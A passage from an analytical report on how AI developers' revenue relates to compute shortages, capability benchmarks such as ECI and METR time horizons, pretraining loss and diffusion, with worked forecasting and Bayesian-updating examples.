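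A contract for more computing capacity doesn't end a shortage immediately. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and working chips. LongYield expected the capacity from Anthropic's new funding pledges to take 18 to 24 months to arrive. Anthropic shortened the wait by renting an existing data centre. In May it agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, which the rival developer xAI had built, and part of a second site. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. It also says the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% during 2026.

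Anthropic paid a lot to get computing capacity quickly. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, about half of it ($5.0 billion) on short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes this from the amended filing, where Anthropic attributes its loss mainly to these commitments and a charge for matching employees' donations. A shortage of money probably didn't hold Anthropic back. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' computing capacity.

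### How a jump becomes a slope

Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That is about 12% a month for Anthropic and 10% for OpenAI.

A hypothetical company earns $1 billion a month, and its capacity grows fourfold a year. A new model triples demand overnight, with prices unchanged. The table shows how capacity growth affects the lag in revenue if all the company's chips were busy on the day of the release, and if it could have served 30% more.

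| Months after release | Demand ($ billion a month) | Revenue, no spare capacity | Revenue, 30% spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The time that the company without spare capacity needs to catch up with demand is:

months = 12 × ln(3) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 9.5

If its capacity grew only threefold a year, it would need twelve months. An outsider would see revenue grow by a steady 12% a month. If a shortage had already been limiting sales before the release, revenue would already have been growing at that pace, and the release would have no visible effect on it. At the company with spare capacity, the outsider would correctly measure a short lag but see an immediate jump of only 30%, even though demand had risen by 200%.

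OpenAI's steady revenue growth through the releases of o1-preview, the image generator and GPT-5 looks somewhat like this. But as with Friar's figures, the close match between revenue growth and computing growth doesn't show which drove the other.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, grew much faster than its chips could have allowed if revenue per chip had stayed constant. The next table shows its quarterly revenue divided by its spending on computing. The first-quarter cost comes from press reports cited by Epoch AI, and the second-quarter cost from the filing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

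| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing cost ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | about 3 | about $1.60 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.07 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | nearly 10 | about $1.70 |

If Anthropic had earned only as much per dollar of computing in the second quarter as in the first, its revenue would have been about $9 billion instead of $11.6 billion. A developer can get more out of scarce chips by raising prices, moving chips from research to customers, or running its models more efficiently. Efficiency gains can be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The delay in the hypothetical example is therefore close to the longest a real company would face.

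A shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain the lag after Opus 4.5, because growth sped up in January and Anthropic tightened its limits only in March. The shortage probably made the spring surge smaller. It doesn't explain the slow third quarter well, since Anthropic's spending on computing rose by more than 70% that quarter while its revenue rose by 47%. Higher chip prices and training account for some of that spending, but the rival models and unpopular releases that Mowshowitz lists explain the slow quarter better. A lack of chips didn't hold back Copilot either, since most people with a paid licence didn't use it in a typical week.

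### Few cases and many factors

The opening table has 17 rows, several of them from the same two companies, so it can't cover all 64 combinations of the six yes-or-no factors. The factors also tend to occur together. Programmers could often start using Claude Code on their own, pay by usage and test the results, and by the time Opus 4.5 came out, the agent could finish whole tasks. Copilot differed on nearly every factor, so comparing the two products supports each explanation about equally and doesn't show which factor matters most.

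With only a few cases, an irrelevant factor can also look important. Suppose we class eight releases as fast or slow to earn revenue, and a factor matches each one no better than a coin toss would. It will match at least seven of the eight about 3.5% of the time. Someone who tries six such factors has a 19% chance of finding at least one that does this well, and a higher chance if they pick the factors after seeing which releases were fast.

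Comparisons in which only one thing changed are stronger evidence than the whole table. StackBlitz tried the same idea in February and July 2024, and the main difference was the model. ChatGPT Plus subscribers used reasoning far more within days once they no longer had to choose it from a menu. The nearest equivalent for approval is the finding in *The GenAI Divide* that employees used personal AI accounts at far more companies than had bought a subscription. Office workers on Anthropic's plan for large companies spent little even though they had access to the same models as programmers. This is a weaker test of ease of checking, because the office workers may also have had fewer long tasks. GitHub Copilot's move to metered billing in June 2026 could isolate the effect of billing if Microsoft publishes the tool's use and revenue from before and after.

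## Whether revenue leads or lags AI progress

The cases above show how long a released model takes to affect sales. Forecasters also want to know whether fast revenue growth means AI progress is speeding up, and whether revenue shows this sooner or later than direct measures of capability do. Two widely used measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both began rising faster in 2024, but the clearest acceleration in revenue came in early 2026.

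### Two measures of capability

A single benchmark stops being useful once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore built ECI from nearly 40 benchmarks, and has since added more. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a score so that together they best fit all the results. According to Globaia, which displays Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026. The scores rank models but don't measure amounts of work, so a ten-point gain at 130 may not be worth the same to customers as one at 160.

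METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

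METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's November update, in which GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

Time horizons for individual models are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 7.5 hours expected from the earlier trend. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed doubling times by less than 10%.

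Equal multiples of time horizon may not be equal steps in capability, however. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The underlying pace of progress can therefore change while the doubling time stays steady.

### When each one sped up

| Measure | When it sped up | Change |
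|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | April 2024 | 90% faster |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue | 2025 | From 3.1-fold to 4.7-fold growth a year |
| Anthropic's models, on its own version of ECI | October 2025 | 90% faster |
| Anthropic's revenue | January 2026 | From at most tenfold a year to about 45% a month |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Falling seven times as fast |
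| OpenAI's revenue | July 2026 | From 18% a quarter to over 20% in a month |

The first two dates come from Epoch AI, which links both accelerations to reasoning models. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the start of the faster ECI trend to the release of o1-preview in September 2024, so that start date could be off by about half a year.

Part of the faster revenue growth in 2025 comes from combining companies that grow at different rates, rather than from a delayed response to AI progress. Suppose that from the start of 2024 OpenAI's revenue grew 3.2-fold a year from $2 billion, and Anthropic's grew tenfold a year from $0.1 billion. Their combined revenue would grow 3.5-fold in the first year and 4.1-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth sped up, because Anthropic would make up a larger share of the total. This increase is over a third of the reported acceleration, and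 an error in the revenue figure for the end of 2024 could account for the rest.

The two companies' models also began improving faster at different times. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the ECI acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue had no visible acceleration to match, while Anthropic's revenue growth sped up about three months after its models began improving faster. Faster improvement was therefore not enough by itself to speed up revenue growth. When Anthropic's models accelerated, the company already sold a coding agent and billed most customers by use.

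Outsiders still learned of Anthropic's acceleration from its revenue first. The company announced a $14 billion revenue run rate on 12 February 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated the acceleration only in November. Revenue can lag a capability by months and still be the earlier public signal, because a change in the trend of test scores becomes visible only after several models.

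The trend in the best ECI score did not change as sharply in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a gain of 20 points compared with the usual 14. Some of that gain may come from rescaling, since o3 has a score of 147 in one list and 149 in another.

### Models that are not on sale

Revenue can reflect only the models available to customers. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale that spring.

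OpenAI has published one measurement that includes an unreleased model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. They left the internal model out of the fit and plotted it separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

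The cause and size of the break are open to dispute. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of held-out data from its own code, and Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Progress of this kind could be real but not continue at the same pace.

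Loss is also a poor guide to revenue. Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's revenue grew about a hundredfold in that time. METR's hypothesis for why ECI did not break with loss in 2026 is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

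Unreleased models matter most for forecasts of transformative AI when developers use them to speed up their own research, because that use brings in no revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at API prices and found that it was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing that autumn.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI research tools help Anthropic. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if the tools have doubled the overall pace of progress, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of the work done, so AI must have multiplied that work four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the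 estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find.

This depends on a simple model and on AI being the cause of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI was the cause. But even a much smaller effect could speed up research progress while revenue stays flat.

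### Work that benchmarks miss

Revenue can also reflect usefulness that test scores miss. Claude Opus 4.5 gained only a few points on a leading coding benchmark, yet Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in about four months. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on ECI but differed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% in hand grading, 17 points below Fable, and that neither model met the standard expected of employees.

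Real work often lacks the clear instructions and automatic checks of a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

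Customers pay for this messier work, so their spending is a useful check on benchmark scores. But spending also depends on prices, billing terms and competition, and much of it comes from a small number of heavy users, most of them programming. A surge in revenue is better evidence that agents have become useful to those heavy users than that they can do office work in general.

### From revenue to computing power

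You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Revenue can therefore lead progress. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Revenue takes longer to affect AI progress when it has to fund new data centres. These can take 18 to 24 months to come online, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. On that timeline, high sales in autumn 2026 would affect models finished in the second half of 2028 or later.

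Developers plan their spending before the revenue arrives, though. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, more than eight years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors and suppliers agree to such plans because they expect sales to keep growing, so investment depends on expected revenue as much as on money already earned. A few disappointing quarters could reduce later investment even if the models were still improving quickly.

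Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times as much compute as the largest when it was written, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from this trend. If AI developers' revenue tripled every year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would go from the $105 billion they reached in August 2026 to more than $300 billion within a year.

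### Progress or diffusion

How well revenue measures AI progress depends on how quickly people adopt what the models can already do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption is slow. After a method is invented, companies must build products around it, and then people and organisations must change how they work, which took factories decades in the case of electricity. On this view, AI can advance rapidly in laboratories while the economy changes slowly, so low revenue is weak evidence about what the models can do.

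Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in a December 2025 essay that slow diffusion is often an excuse for missing capability. He reasoned that an AI that could do an employee's job would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes and copies of it could share what they learned. Companies hire people all the time despite the cost and risk. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel argued that AI developers earn so little of this because their models can't yet do the work.

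Dario Amodei replied in a February 2026 interview with Patel that diffusion is very fast but not instant. Individual programmers adopt a tool like Claude Code sooner than large companies, which take longer to approve it. Amodei cited Anthropic's roughly tenfold annual revenue growth as evidence that diffusion is fast. He heads a company that sells AI, so he had reason to present slow sales as a temporary delay, but the order in which customers adopted coding agents is consistent with his account.

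Diffusion clearly accounts for some revenue growth, since OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2024 without another advance on the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds it very plausible that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology, though it is less clear how much more each person uses it. Such fast adoption counts against the version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that predicts the slowest diffusion. Microsoft 365 Copilot's sales fit their view better, but Patel can point out that most employees who already had a licence didn't use it in a typical week. A product that wasn't useful enough explains that better than organisational delay does.

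You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve or frontier AI as a whole eventually saturates. Suppose one level earns $10 billion in its first year, $20 billion in its second and $30 billion a year from then on. If progress stops there, revenue still triples by the third year before levelling off. If an equally valuable level arrives every year and adds to the earlier ones, total revenue is $10 billion, $30 billion, $60 billion and then $90 billion, but annual growth still falls from 200% to 50%. To keep revenue tripling every year, each new level has to be worth far more than the last.

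You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow. One year of growth therefore can't settle the dispute, but diffusion alone would be hard-pressed to explain revenue tripling every year for several more years. Their deliberately naive calculation is that AI revenue would reach the size of today's world economy after about six years of such growth.

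### Updating on a surge and a flat quarter

Bayes' rule shows how much revenue should change the mind of someone who already knows the benchmark scores. Consider a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most computer-based office work by the end of 2029. The 30% already takes the scores into account. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(revenue result if the forecast is true) ÷ P(revenue result if it is false)

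The forecaster must also estimate both probabilities given the scores. Suppose the forecaster put the probability of a revenue surge at 50% if AI is on course for that ability and 25% if it isn't. When revenue surges, the odds that AI is on course double from 0.43 to 0.86, which raises the probability to 46%. The next quarter is flat. Given the earlier surge, the forecaster puts the probability of a flat quarter at 20% if AI is on course and 30% if it isn't.

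| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | | 30% |
| Revenue surge | 2 | 46% |
| Flat quarter | 0.67 | 36% |

These inputs are invented, but they show how a forecaster can count the same progress twice. Someone who ignored the scores might give a surge only a 10% chance if the forecast was false. The likelihood ratio would then be 5, and the probability would rise to 68%. That is too high, because the scores had already made a surge more likely whether or not the forecast was true.

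The flat quarter is also weaker evidence against the forecast if the developers are withholding their best models or have run out of chips. A forecaster who then puts the chance of a flat quarter at 27% if the forecast is true and 30% if it is false would give the forecast a final probability of 44% instead of 36%. A flat quarter at one company is weaker evidence still if customers have moved to a rival, as some of OpenAI's may have done in the autumn of 2026.

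A single improvement in coding agents can produce several consecutive quarters of fast revenue growth as customers gradually adopt it, so those quarters are not independent evidence. If four quarters were independent and each doubled the odds of a hypothesis, together they would raise its probability from 30% to 87%. But once the forecaster has allowed for the improvement, fast growth in the later quarters was likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so most of the update should come from the first quarter.
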